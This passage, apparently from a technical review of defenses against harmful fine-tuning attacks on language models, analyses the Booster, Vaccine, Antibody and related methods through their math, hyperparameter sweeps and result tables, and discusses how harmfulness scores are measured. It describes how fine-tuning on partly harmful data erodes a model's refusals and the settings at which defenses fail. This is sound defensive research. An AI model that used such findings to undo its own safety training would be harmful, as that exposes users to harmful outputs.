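Booster's bracket is approximately α times the length of the harmful gradient. To see why, write g for ∇h(w) and u for the unit vector g/‖g‖. Let H be the Hessian of h, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

h(w − αu) ≈ h(w) − α g·u + ½α² uᵀHu.

Since g·u = ‖g‖, the bracket is

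h(w) − h(w − αu) ≈ α‖g‖ − ½α² uᵀHu.

For small α the first term dominates, so Booster is roughly minimizing f(w) + λα‖∇h(w)‖. With the default settings, the coefficient λα is 0.5.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its harmful loss is h(w) = ½k(w − 1)², where k sets how steep the loss is. The aligned model is at w = 0 and the fully harmful model is at w = 1. The gradient at 0 is −k, so a simulated step of length 0.1 moves the weight to 0.1.

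- If k = 4, the harmful loss falls from 2.00 to 1.62, a drop of 0.38. The approximation α‖∇h‖ gives 0.40.
- If k = 1, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.405, a drop of 0.095. The approximation gives 0.10.

The same step gains the attacker a quarter as much on the shallower curve, and Booster's penalty is lower by the same factor.

The update in the training step is also an approximation, because the shifted point w − αu depends on w in two ways. Changing w moves the starting point and also turns the direction u. Huang and colleagues ignore the turning, since computing it would require the Hessian of a model with billions of weights. What they keep is

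∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αu) ≈ αHu,

which is the gradient of α‖g‖. The part they drop is approximately

−(α²/‖g‖) H(I − uuᵀ)Hu,

where I is the identity matrix and I − uuᵀ removes whatever lies along u. This is of order α², while the part they keep is of order α, so for a short step the loss of accuracy is small. In the one-weight example the dropped part is exactly zero, because a direction on a line has no room to turn.

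The approximation breaks down when ‖g‖ is near zero, because the dropped term has ‖g‖ in its denominator. The direction of the attacker's step also becomes harder to predict, since batch noise can change the direction of a very small gradient. Booster's training shrinks ‖g‖, so the approximation gets worse as the method succeeds.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022) had used almost the same calculation on image classifiers in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*. They penalize the gradient norm of the ordinary training loss to steer training toward flat minima, and they also estimate the Hessian term from the difference between two gradients. Their penalty cut one network's error rate on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark from 18.99% to 16.02%, so the shortcut can work. They warn that the step must be short enough for the Taylor expansion to hold but long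 enough for the two gradients to differ measurably. The same applies to Booster's step length, α, and Huang and colleagues found that the defense failed when α was 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues also show that sharpness-aware minimization, the method that Vaccine resembles, is a special case of their penalty. Their penalty flattens the loss being minimized, so the model ends up in a wide minimum, whereas Booster flattens a loss that should stay high and aims for a plateau above the minimum.

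### Harmful answers stay fairly probable

Huang and colleagues found that a Booster-aligned model starts closer to harmful answers than an ordinarily aligned one, which they call "a strange phenomenon". Llama2-7B's loss on the harmful dataset was 1.582 before alignment, 3.920 after 10,000 steps of SFT on safe answers, and 1.736 after 10,000 steps of Booster. Both aligned models had learned the safe answers well, with losses on the alignment dataset of 0.013 for SFT and 0.019 for Booster.

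If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the SFT model assigns each next token of a harmful answer a typical probability of about e^−3.920, or 2%. The Booster model assigns about 18%, not far below the 21% that the model assigned before alignment.

A model can refuse harmful requests and still have a low loss on harmful answers, because the loss at each position is computed as if the model had already written the earlier tokens of the answer. A model might almost always begin with a refusal but continue a harmful answer fluently if given its opening, and averaging the loss over a long answer would hide how improbable that opening is. Booster-aligned models do refuse harmful requests. In a test on Gemma2-9B before any user fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.7 with Booster and 1.5 with SFT.

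Huang and colleagues conjecture that their penalty changes how learning safe answers affects the harmful loss. The derivation above suggests a more specific explanation. The penalty moves the weights along −Hu, which changes the harmful loss in proportion to −uᵀHu. This lowers the harmful loss if it curves upward along its gradient, like the inside of a bowl. In the one-weight example, training could reduce the slope at the model's position by lowering k, which makes the bowl shallower, or by moving w toward 1, where the bowl is flat because the model is fully harmful. Only the alignment loss f opposes the move toward 1. The penalty may therefore be lowering the harmful loss while f raises it, which would leave it near its original value. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't report the curvature.

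During the attack, the SFT model's harmful loss starts high and drops sharply, while Booster's starts low and declines slowly. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on data that is 10% harmful, the SFT model has the lower loss. The one-weight example behaves the same way under plain gradient descent. With a learning rate of 0.05, the loss starts at 2.00 for k = 4 and at 0.50 for k = 1. Both are about 0.33 after four steps, and after ten the loss is 0.02 for k = 4 and 0.18 for k = 1.

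So a high harmful loss after alignment is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. An experiment in the RepNoise paper supports this. Rosati and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise a model's harmful loss directly. After an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate, the model's harmfulness was 0.74, the same as the undefended model's.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two obstacles for an attacker: the gap between the starting loss and the target loss, and the difficulty of the path between them. RepNoise is designed to increase both, while Booster works only on the path. The two methods also rest on opposite views of the path, since large gradients are an obstacle to the attacker in the theory behind RepNoise but a help in Booster's. Booster's view is correct for ordinary gradient descent, where a step with learning rate η lowers the harmful loss by about η‖∇h‖².

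Under the immunization conditions, slowing the attacker down without moving the starting point gives only weak resistance. How many extra steps the attacker needs depends on how far the flat region extends, and Booster simulates only one short step. By a rough estimate, that step covers about the distance of two or three real ones, while the standard attack runs for 2,000 steps. The estimate assumes LoRA matrices of rank 32 on two attention projections in every layer of Llama2-7B, which would contain about 17 million weights. In a typical step, AdamW, the optimizer in the user's stage, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate of 0.00001, so a whole step has a length of up to 0.00001 × √17,000,000 ≈ 0.04.

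AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, which cancels out any uniform shrinkage. In the one-weight example, an optimizer that always takes steps of length 0.1 gets from 0 to 1 in ten steps, whether k is 4 or 1. If a user's data were entirely harmful, a smaller harmful gradient might therefore slow the attacker less than the formula for plain gradient descent implies. In a mixed dataset, the harmful and task examples both affect the direction of each step, so shrinking the harmful gradients does reduce their influence. Part of Booster's success in the standard test may therefore depend on 90% of the data being harmless.

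The objective also has no term for trainability. It penalizes the slope of the harmful loss but does not constrain the slope of any harmless task's loss, so only experiments can show whether the model can still learn such tasks.

### Antibody's flat regions and weighted samples

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, arrive at nearly the same penalty from a different starting point. They look for weights at which the harmful loss is flat in every direction that would lower it. Their measure of sharpness, in Booster's notation, is

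S(w) = h(w) − min h(v), over all v within distance α of w.

S is the most an attacker could gain by moving the weights a distance of up to α. Among the weights that minimize S, the method selects those with the lowest alignment loss f. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the minimum over v with one normalized gradient step of length 0.1, which turns S into the bracketed term in Booster's objective.

Their alignment stage differs from Booster in how it balances the two goals. At each step they look for the update direction d that is closest to the alignment gradient ∇f, subject to the condition that d reduces sharpness by at least a set amount: ∇S·d ≥ a. The solution is

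d = ∇f + λₜ∇S, where λₜ = max{0, (a − ∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖²}.

If λₜ were constant, this would be Booster's update. Nguyen and colleagues set a = ξ‖∇S‖² with ξ = 5, which simplifies the formula to

λₜ = max{0, 5 − (∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖²}.

When the two gradients are perpendicular, λₜ is 5, the same as Booster's default. It is smaller when learning the safe answers already flattens the harmful loss, and larger when the two goals conflict. For example, if ∇S·∇f = −0.2 and ‖∇S‖² = 0.05, then λₜ = 5 + 4 = 9.

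The evidence that the adaptive λ helps is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that adding it to Booster consistently lowered the harmful score, for example from 15.88 to 8.97 on AGNEWS. But in their ablation on GSM8K, a model trained with only Antibody's adaptive sharpness penalty had a harmful score of 13.02, compared with 9.06 for ordinary Booster in the same setting. These results are hard to reconcile because using that penalty alone should be the same method as Booster with an adaptive λ.

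Nguyen and colleagues have more direct evidence that the flattening itself works. They measured the gradient of each example separately at the start of the user's fine-tuning. In the model from Antibody's alignment stage, harmful examples had smaller gradients than in an SFT-aligned model, and smaller gradients than benign examples. Antibody therefore achieves, at least at the start of fine-tuning, a selective effect that Booster's objective does not guarantee. They note that even small harmful gradients can add up over many steps.

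For this reason, Antibody also changes the user's fine-tuning, so it is no longer a pure alignment-stage defense. It gives every example in a batch a weight that depends on how the model currently rates its answer. For a prompt x with answer y, the score is

r = log [ P(y | x) / P(refusal | x) ],

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A safety-trained model should find the refusal more probable than a harmful answer, which gives a low score, and should find the right answer to a math problem more probable than a refusal. A softmax turns the scores in each batch into weights that add up to 1. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −1, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05, so the second example would have almost no influence on the update.

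The weighting works only while the model remains more likely to refuse harmful requests than comply with them during the attack. Antibody therefore adds another term to the alignment stage, which trains the model to give stock refusals to harmful requests after the simulated harmful step has changed its weights.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B with a harmful ratio of 20%. They found that the alignment, attack and evaluation data in earlier papers overlapped, so they built separate sets. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the fine-tune accuracy. The results are averages over three runs, except for AlpacaEval, which was run once.

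| Method | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 | 33.6 / 62.6 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 19.0 / 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 | 7.0 / 63.5 |

Antibody had an average harmful score of 7.04 and an average accuracy of 63.51, compared with 19.04 and 65.20 for Booster. On the three tasks with short or checkable answers, Antibody almost eliminated unsafe answers with little or no loss of accuracy. On AlpacaEval, however, it left about a quarter of the answers unsafe and did worse on the user's task than the undefended baseline. One possible reason is that harmful answers look much more like answers to open-ended instructions than like sentiment labels, which would make it harder to suppress harmful answers without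 also suppressing useful ones.

Most of the improvement comes from the parts that Booster lacks. On GSM8K, the sharpness penalty alone lowered the harmful score from 23.94 to 13.02. Adding example weighting lowered it to 4.44, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.24. The refusal term did not consistently help without the weighting. When Nguyen and colleagues added only the refusal term to Booster, the harmful score fell from 9.06 to 5.34 with 1,000 user examples but rose from 44.49 to 48.45 with 2,500.

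Antibody acts in both stages, so it is fairer to compare it with Booster followed by Lisa, a fine-tuning-stage defense that alternates between training on the user's data and training on safety data. On SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, this combination had an average harmful score of 1.84 on Llama2-7B, close to Antibody's 1.32, though its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination had the lower harmful score, 2.72 against 4.71. Much of Antibody's advantage over Booster thus seems to come from having any defense at all during the user's training. A provider can add such a defense only where it controls that training, so Antibody's weighting would not help with open weights or a service like Tinker.

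### Combining Booster with Vaccine

Vaccine and Booster can run together in the alignment stage, because they change different parts of the objective. Huang and colleagues replace the alignment loss f in Booster with Vaccine's loss under the worst shift of the hidden activations:

min over w of { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w, ε) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ] }.

The shift ε doesn't appear in the bracket, so the worst shift is the same as in Vaccine alone. Each step needs two passes on safe answers for Vaccine and two on harmful answers for Booster.

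Combining Vaccine with Booster gave an average harmful score of 41.20, compared with 45.08 for Booster alone and 62.12 for Vaccine alone. These tests used SST2 with only 500 alignment examples, a tenth of the usual number, and between 500 and 2,500 user examples. The combination scored 2.8 to 6.2 points lower than Booster at all five sample sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation even without error bars. But its fine-tune accuracy was also lower than Booster's at all five, by an average of 0.74 points.

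Adding Vaccine to Booster reduces the harmful score less than using more alignment data can. With 1,000 user examples, Vaccine lowered the score from 26.6 to 23.8, while Booster alone scored 8.3 with the usual 5,000 alignment examples. The paper doesn't test the combination with that many alignment examples, so it is unclear whether Vaccine still helps when Booster has enough data.

Akram and colleagues later tried their own version of the Vaccine and Booster combination, with the stronger per-layer shifts described earlier. After the attack, it had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, but Booster alone kept the highest refusal rate, 50%. They suggest that Vaccine mainly makes the content of answers less harmful, while Booster mainly preserves refusals. There is little evidence for the claim about Booster, because 50% of ten prompts is only five refusals and raising λ didn't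 steadily increase the refusal rate.

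## Reported trade-offs between safety and task accuracy

Papers on alignment-stage defenses usually report one harmful score (HS) and one fine-tune accuracy (FA) for each method. But each method has at least one setting that controls its strength, and a different value would have produced a different pair of results.

### Reading a trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, an experimenter aligns copies of the model at several strengths, runs the same attack on each copy, and plots HS against FA. One setting is clearly better than another if its HS is lower and its FA is at least as high. Otherwise the choice depends on how much accuracy a provider would give up to lower HS by one point.

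Preserving safety can greatly reduce task accuracy. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method that reduces forgetting by penalizing changes to weights that mattered in earlier training. With a very strong EWC penalty during user fine-tuning, the model ended with an HS of 43.0 and an FA of 54.4 on SST2, so it had kept its safety mostly by not learning the task. With a penalty a thousand times weaker, it ended with an HS of 44.6 and an FA of 92.2.

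Whether a defense "preserves" accuracy also depends on the reference. The Vaccine paper has two of them, the SFT baseline and a model with no safety training at all. These are the accuracies of Llama2-7B on SST2:

| Alignment | Clean user data | 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| SFT baseline | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Vaccine | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Vaccine lowers task accuracy by 0.6 points relative to SFT when the fine-tuning data is poisoned, and by 3.0 points relative to the model without safety training when the data is clean. SFT is the right baseline for a provider who will do safety training anyway and wants to know how much more accuracy the defense loses. The model without safety training is closer to what a customer cares about, which is how well the model could have learned the task.

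Accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data deserves more attention than it usually gets, since most customers have no harmful data. Vaccine's accuracy rose with the share of harmful data, from 92.6% with none to 95.0% when a fifth of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on harmful data may undo the slight damage Vaccine's perturbation does to task learning, though it also undoes some of the alignment. If so, results measured under attack understate how much accuracy customers with clean data lose by using Vaccine.

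Reported averages over tasks can also be wrong. In the T-Vaccine paper, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 50.2 over three tasks for the model without safety training, which would mean that SFT alignment raised accuracy by 17 points. The three accuracies actually average 66.9, just below the SFT baseline's 67.3.

### Vaccine's curve on SST2

Vaccine's strength setting is the perturbation intensity ρ. Huang and colleagues swept it over three orders of magnitude on SST2.

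| ρ | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

As ρ rises from 1 to 10, HS falls by 10.2 points and FA by 5.4. Most of the accuracy loss occurs between ρ = 5 and ρ = 10, where FA falls by 3.8 points and HS by only 2.0. Raising ρ from 1 to 2 lowers HS by 5.4 points and FA by 0.8. At ρ = 10 the model gets 11% of the reviews wrong, about twice as many as at ρ = 1.

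The differences in the upper half of the table are probably noise. Huang and colleagues used 500 test items for each measure, which gives a standard error (the typical error due to the choice of items) of about 1 point for an accuracy near 94% and about 2 points for an HS near 50%. Training adds more variation. The paper reports the default SST2 experiment several times, and Vaccine's HS ranges from 48.2 to 50.4 and its FA from 92.4 to 93.8. The SFT baseline's HS ranges from 55.2 to 59.2. These results suggest that Vaccine has no measurable effect up to ρ = 1, helps somewhat between 2 and 5, and substantially reduces accuracy by the time ρ reaches 10.

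Perturbing less often may give a better trade-off than perturbing less strongly. Perturbing only every hundredth step gave an FA of 95.2, compared with 92.4 when perturbing at every step, and HS was still 51.0. This result was better on both measures than all three weak settings in the table. However, it comes from a single run, and its FA is higher than the SFT baseline's, which suggests some luck.

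Vaccine seems to slow learning more than it limits the accuracy a model can reach. With 5% harmful data, the SFT baseline led Vaccine by 2.2 points of accuracy when the user supplied 500 examples and by 0.6 points with 2,500. Vaccine needed 1,000 examples to reach an accuracy of 93.0, which the baseline reached with 500. Every run lasted 20 epochs, so twice the examples also meant twice the steps. The extra steps would count against Vaccine under Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition, even though the final accuracies are close.

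T-Vaccine's curves have a similar shape. Its accuracy stayed between 91.8 and 92.6 for ρ from 1 to 5, then dropped to 90.6 at ρ = 6. Raising the number of perturbed layers from 10 to 17 left HS at 14.2 and lowered accuracy from 92.4 to 91.2.

### Booster's working range

In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues separately varied the penalty strength λ (5 by default) and the simulated step length α (0.1 by default) on SST2.

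| Setting | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 25.6 | 93.4 |
| Defaults | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| λ = 20 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| λ = 50 | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| λ = 100 | 77.2 | 93.6 |
| α = 0 (no defense) | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| α = 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| α = 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |

Booster works only within a range of λ and α values, and a fivefold increase in either can be enough to leave it (from 20 to 100 for λ, or from 0.1 to 0.5 for α). Outside that range, HS rises from under 5 to over 77 while accuracy barely changes, so this is hardly a trade-off. The model becomes much less safe than one with no defense, and about as unsafe as the models without safety training in the Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers.

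A provider who tracked only task accuracy would miss this failure, because the model with λ = 100 has the worst HS in its sweep but ties for the highest accuracy. Accuracy fell noticeably, to 89.1, only when Huang and colleagues made the simulated step even longer, and by then HS was 78.0. The sweep reports HS only after the attack, so it is unclear whether a safety test of the aligned model would catch the failure or the provider would have to attack its own model to find it.

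Booster seems to fail for different reasons at λ = 50 and at α = 0.5. For short steps, the product λα measures the strength of its penalty. The product is 2 at λ = 20, where the defense works very well, and 5 at λ = 50, where it has started to fail. At α = 0.5 and the default λ, the product is 2.5, so if only strength mattered, HS should be somewhere between 5 and 23, but it was 72.4. The more likely problem is the step's length, because the approximations behind the update hold only for short steps. Huang and colleagues similarly think that a large λ keeps the model from learning the safe answers well, and that a long step makes training unstable and no longer resembles a real harmful step.

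The number of harmful examples used in alignment also has a sharp threshold. HS was 54.0 with 20 examples and 5.1 with 50. In a harsher test by Nguyen and colleagues, with a harmful ratio of 20%, enlarging Booster's alignment and harmful datasets from 1,000 to 4,972 examples each lowered the average HS over three tasks from 39.3 to 13.1, while average accuracy stayed at 65.2. For a provider that has the data, adding data is a better way to improve safety than raising λ.

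Good settings don't carry over reliably from one experiment to another. For Vaccine, Liu and colleagues used ρ = 2, the Booster paper used ρ = 5 after a search that stopped at 10, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searched up to 200 and chose 20. On the SST2 curve above, 20 would be well into the range where task accuracy drops substantially. For Booster, the same 2026 paper used λ = 10 and α = 0.02, a shorter simulated step than the default.

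*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on safety-trained models, includes a 30-trial search over Booster's settings, with the step size α sampled uniformly between 0.01 and 0.5. About four fifths of that interval lies above the default of 0.1, and every value above 0.1 tested in the original sweep failed. If the trials were spread evenly, only five or six would have used a step size at or below the default, so the search may not have covered that range thoroughly.

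### The 2.64-point gain over SFT

Huang and colleagues report that Booster raises accuracy on SST2 by an average of 2.64 points over the SFT baseline across five proportions of harmful data.

| Harmful share | SFT baseline | Booster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.54 | 92.89 | 11.35 |
| 5% | 91.74 | 92.32 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 93.12 | 93.23 | 0.11 |
| 15% | 92.66 | 93.35 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 92.89 | 93.35 | 0.46 |

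Most of Booster's 2.64-point average lead comes from the clean-data row, where the baseline did unusually badly. Booster leads by 11.35 points in that row, which adds 11.35/5 = 2.27 points to the average. In the other four rows, it leads by an average of 0.46 points, or about four of the 872 test reviews.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the SFT-aligned baseline overfits to refusals and so refuses harmless requests too, whereas Booster's penalty keeps training from concentrating on the alignment loss alone. Some of their other results fit this explanation. The baseline also does badly when there is little user data to counteract the overfitting. With 500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, its accuracy is 85.4, compared with 92.7 for Booster. Replacing 50 of 1,000 clean examples with harmful ones raises the baseline's accuracy by ten points, even though the model then sees fewer movie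 reviews. Harmful examples train a model to answer instead of refusing, so they could plausibly reduce its refusals of harmless requests.

Lisa's results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Lisa starts from the same SFT-aligned model and then trains it on more safe answers. If too much training on refusals were the only problem, Lisa should do no better than the baseline on clean data, but it reaches 86.9 compared with the baseline's 81.5. Lisa also limits how far the weights move at each stage, which might help in some other way, or the baseline's score may partly be due to an unlucky run. Counting how many of the baseline's wrong answers were refusals would help settle this, but the paper gives only the accuracy.

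SFT-aligned models sometimes do well on clean data. The Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers both report an accuracy of 94.2 for the SFT baseline on clean SST2 data, higher than Booster's 92.9. The T-Vaccine and Booster experiments both used 2,000 user-stage steps, but the T-Vaccine experiment used 4,000 alignment steps, compared with 10,000 for Booster. This difference is consistent with overfitting, and it means a provider could avoid the problem by training less on refusals.

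The baseline is a little artificial because its alignment data consists only of harmful requests with safe answers, which teach the model little about responding to instructions beyond refusing. A provider would normally include ordinary helpful answers too, which should make overfitting to refusals less likely and might remove much of Booster's advantage on clean data. None of these experiments tests that.

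### Accuracy on grade-school math

Nearly every method scores between 92% and 95% on SST2, so differences between methods are easier to see on GSM8K. The table gives fine-tuning accuracy (FA) on GSM8K from four papers. Because the papers use different data, training and attacks, numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test and model | No safety training | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
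| Vaccine paper, Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 23.4 | 22.4 | – |
| T-Vaccine paper, Llama2-7B | 18.8 | 17.6 | 14.0 | – |
| Booster paper, Llama2-7B | – | 16.1 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Booster paper, Gemma2-9B | – | 59.5 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Booster paper, Qwen2-7B | – | 66.8 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama2-7B | – | 10.9 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | – | 56.7 | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | – | 64.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |

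In the Vaccine paper, ordinary safety training (SFT) lowers GSM8K accuracy by 4.4 points, and Vaccine lowers it by one point more. The combined loss is almost a fifth of the problems that the model without safety training could solve. The one-point difference between SFT and Vaccine amounts to only five test problems, and it was 3.0 points when Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K again in a test of LoRA adapters. The first comparison may also have used a milder attack than the paper's default of 10% harmful data, since its SST2 results are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for 5%.

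Tests by other groups and the Booster paper mostly found a larger loss of accuracy. Vaccine trails the SFT baseline in seven of the eight rows, by up to 7.0 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that, averaged over their four tasks, Vaccine had a higher HS than the baseline (40.9 against 33.6) and lower accuracy (60.0 against 62.6). If that result is typical, plain SFT is both safer and more accurate than Vaccine with those settings.

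Booster does much better, beating the baseline in five of six rows. The exception is Gemma2-9B in the Booster paper, where it loses 1.1 points, though it gains 2.2 in the later test. The gain on GSM8K, unlike the one on SST2, does not depend on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster led by 4.3 points on clean GSM8K data and by 4.1 to 5.5 points when 5% to 25% of the data was harmful. They found no gain on SST2 with Llama2-7B.

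Booster's advantage on GSM8K looks real, but the baseline's overfitting to refusals doesn't explain it very well. Harmful data should have eliminated the overfitting, as it apparently did on SST2, but the gap on GSM8K remains. Training only on refusals may make long, substantive answers less probable in general, which would hurt most on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning. Booster leaves even harmful answers about as probable as they were before alignment, and it may do the same for other long answers. Neither paper includes a model without safety training, so Booster may only be recovering some of the accuracy lost to ordinary safety training.

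In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues also tested their aligned Gemma2-9B models on GSM8K before any user fine-tuning, which helps separate a defense's effect on existing abilities from its effect on learning.

| Alignment | Before user fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | 13.8 | 59.5 |
| RepNoise | 12.8 | 57.1 |
| Vaccine | 9.5 | 52.5 |
| Booster | 13.4 | 58.4 |

Vaccine starts 4.3 points behind the baseline and finishes 7.0 behind, so it reduces stability (performance as released) and probably reduces trainability by a smaller amount. Booster is close to the baseline at both points. All four starting accuracies are very low for a model that solves more than half of the problems after training on 900 examples. As on SST2, much of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in a usable form, so even GSM8K may be a weak test of learning a new skill.

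On the remaining two tasks, the differences are small or hard to measure. The Booster paper reports AGNEWS accuracies of 85.9 for SFT, 86.1 for Vaccine and 87.2 for Booster. On AlpacaEval, where FA is based on an AI judge's ratings of open-ended answers, the scores were 45.7, 44.7 and 45.2, respectively. With only 122 test prompts, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a moderate loss of helpfulness would be undetectable.

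### Missing tests

Few of these experiments repeat the training with different random seeds, although the seed can affect results more than the choice of defense. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares its defense, BECON, with RepNoise. In the first run of a 20-epoch attack, RepNoise had the better HS, 15.7 against 27.5 for BECON. The ranking reversed in two further runs, where RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9 while BECON stayed between 24 and 25. The Booster paper has a smaller discrepancy, with an HS of 8.3 for SST2 in its main results and 4.0 for what appears to be the same configuration in its test of harmful-dataset sizes.

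The user datasets are also small, with at most 2,500 examples in the sweeps over sample number and 5,000 in the Vaccine paper's GSM8K runs. GSM8K accuracy was still rising when the Booster paper's sweep ended. Between 500 and 2,000 examples, Booster's accuracy rose from 13.7 to 21.3 and its HS rose from 3.6 to 38.5. A customer with a hard task would want to use the larger number of examples, where the defense is weakest. The usual comparison uses 1,000 examples, when Booster is still fairly safe but accuracy is still rising.

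The four tasks also require little adaptation. A customer might want a model to write code in an unfamiliar language or learn the terminology of a specialized field. Either could require larger changes to the weights, which a defense that resists change could hinder.

A provider has to choose ρ, λ and α before it sees any customer's data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Booster's best settings vary by task, and they used one configuration for all four tasks in their main comparison to keep it fair. But the attack data came from the same source as the alignment data. A stricter test would choose the settings using one source of harmful data and one task, then report HS and FA on others. Booster's results worsen sharply outside its working range, and a setting that is safe in one case could be far outside that range in another.

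## How harmfulness is measured after fine-tuning

Comparisons between defenses depend on how experimenters turn a model's answers into a harmful score (HS) or an attack success rate (ASR). A different classifier or set of test requests can change which of two models looks safer.

### From answers to a score

The model answers each test request once, and the BeaverTails classifier marks each answer safe or unsafe. HS is computed from these labels. Huang and colleagues used 500 requests in the Vaccine paper and 1,000 in the Booster paper.

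The classifier flags harmful content, so a model can score well without refusing anything. For example, when asked how to play Russian roulette, a Vaccine-aligned model explained how to download it as a computer game, and the classifier marked the answer harmless.

A model can also get a low HS because it has stopped answering properly. In the Vaccine paper, Llama2-7B had an HS of 72.6 without safety training. Fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, which consists of movie reviews with no safety content, lowered this to 34.0 because the model learned to reply in single words. Asked where to buy a slave, it answered "market", which the classifier marked harmless. When 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model wrote full sentences again and its HS rose to 73.4.

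Researchers usually measure ASR with a judge model, a general-purpose language model that applies written criteria to each request and answer. Cao and colleagues had one judge label every answer as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or incoherent text, and they counted only compliance as harmful. A deflection avoids the request without refusing it, for example by giving only warnings. Labels like these can distinguish a model that refuses from one that fails to address the request or can no longer write coherently.

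Two judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied when they assessed aligned models and their LoRA fine-tunes. Agreement fell to 93.3% for models fine-tuned on all parameters, whose answers were less fluent. Judges may therefore be least reliable on badly damaged models, which can result from strong attacks or badly tuned defenses.

The names of the metrics vary too. GradShield (Hu et al.) reports an ASR alongside an "HS" on a different scale, which rose from 1.16 before an attack to 4.98 after it. An HS near 5 indicates a very harmful model in GradShield but a very safe one in Booster.

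### Why the same baseline scores 48.6 and 1.3

The SFT baselines in the Vaccine and Booster papers are furthest apart after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Vaccine paper | Booster paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment examples | 2,000, from BeaverTails | 5,000, from an enriched BeaverTails |
| Alignment steps | 20,000 | 10,000 |
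| Alignment learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 |
| User-stage steps | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Test requests | 500 | 1,000 |
| HS after clean SST2 | 48.6 | 1.3 |
| HS with 20% harmful data | 60.0 | 61.7 |

The choice of test requests is unlikely to explain the 47-point gap. Both sets come from BeaverTails, and sampling only 500 requests gives a standard error of about two points.

The scores already differed before the user's training began, so that training doesn't explain the gap either. The Vaccine-aligned model in the Vaccine paper started with an HS of 43.8, while a Vaccine-aligned Gemma2-9B in the Booster paper started at 0.6. The base models differ, but the Booster paper's Llama2-7B models had low scores after clean fine-tuning, which shows that they were well aligned too.

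The remaining possible explanation is the alignment stage. The Vaccine paper's models were not undertrained, since they took twice as many steps as the Booster paper's and fitted their alignment data at least as closely. At the weakest perturbation setting, which is nearly ordinary SFT, their loss on that data was 0.004 at the start of user fine-tuning, compared with 0.013 after SFT in the Booster paper.

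The number of alignment examples is also a poor explanation. In one test in the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues aligned a model using Vaccine with only 500 of the enriched examples, then fine-tuned it on 500 user examples, a tenth of them harmful. The model's HS was 27.7. The Vaccine paper's model had four times as many alignment examples and still scored 42.4 after fine-tuning on clean data.

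The best-fitting explanation is the content of the alignment data. The enriched dataset, which Rosati and colleagues built for RepNoise, pairs harmful requests with refusals. The Vaccine paper used BeaverTails answers labeled safe, which need not be refusals. Sample answers in the Vaccine and Booster papers are consistent with this explanation. The Vaccine-aligned model tends to go along with a question, such as one about Russian roulette, and give an innocuous answer, while the Booster-aligned model declines to help hide a body and explains why. Liu and colleagues also used the enriched data in their T-Vaccine experiments, where the SFT baseline was almost perfectly safe after clean fine-tuning. None of these papers varies only the dataset, so the learning rate and the LoRA rank may also contribute.

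The mismatch affects what HS can show about a defense. Raising the harmful share of the user's data from zero to 20% added 11.4 points to the SFT baseline's HS in the Vaccine paper and 60.4 points in the Booster paper. In the Vaccine paper, most of the unsafe answers occurred even without an attack, so its HS mainly measures how well the original alignment worked. A paper can separate the effect of the attack from the quality of the original alignment by reporting HS before and after the attack.

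### Disagreement between judges

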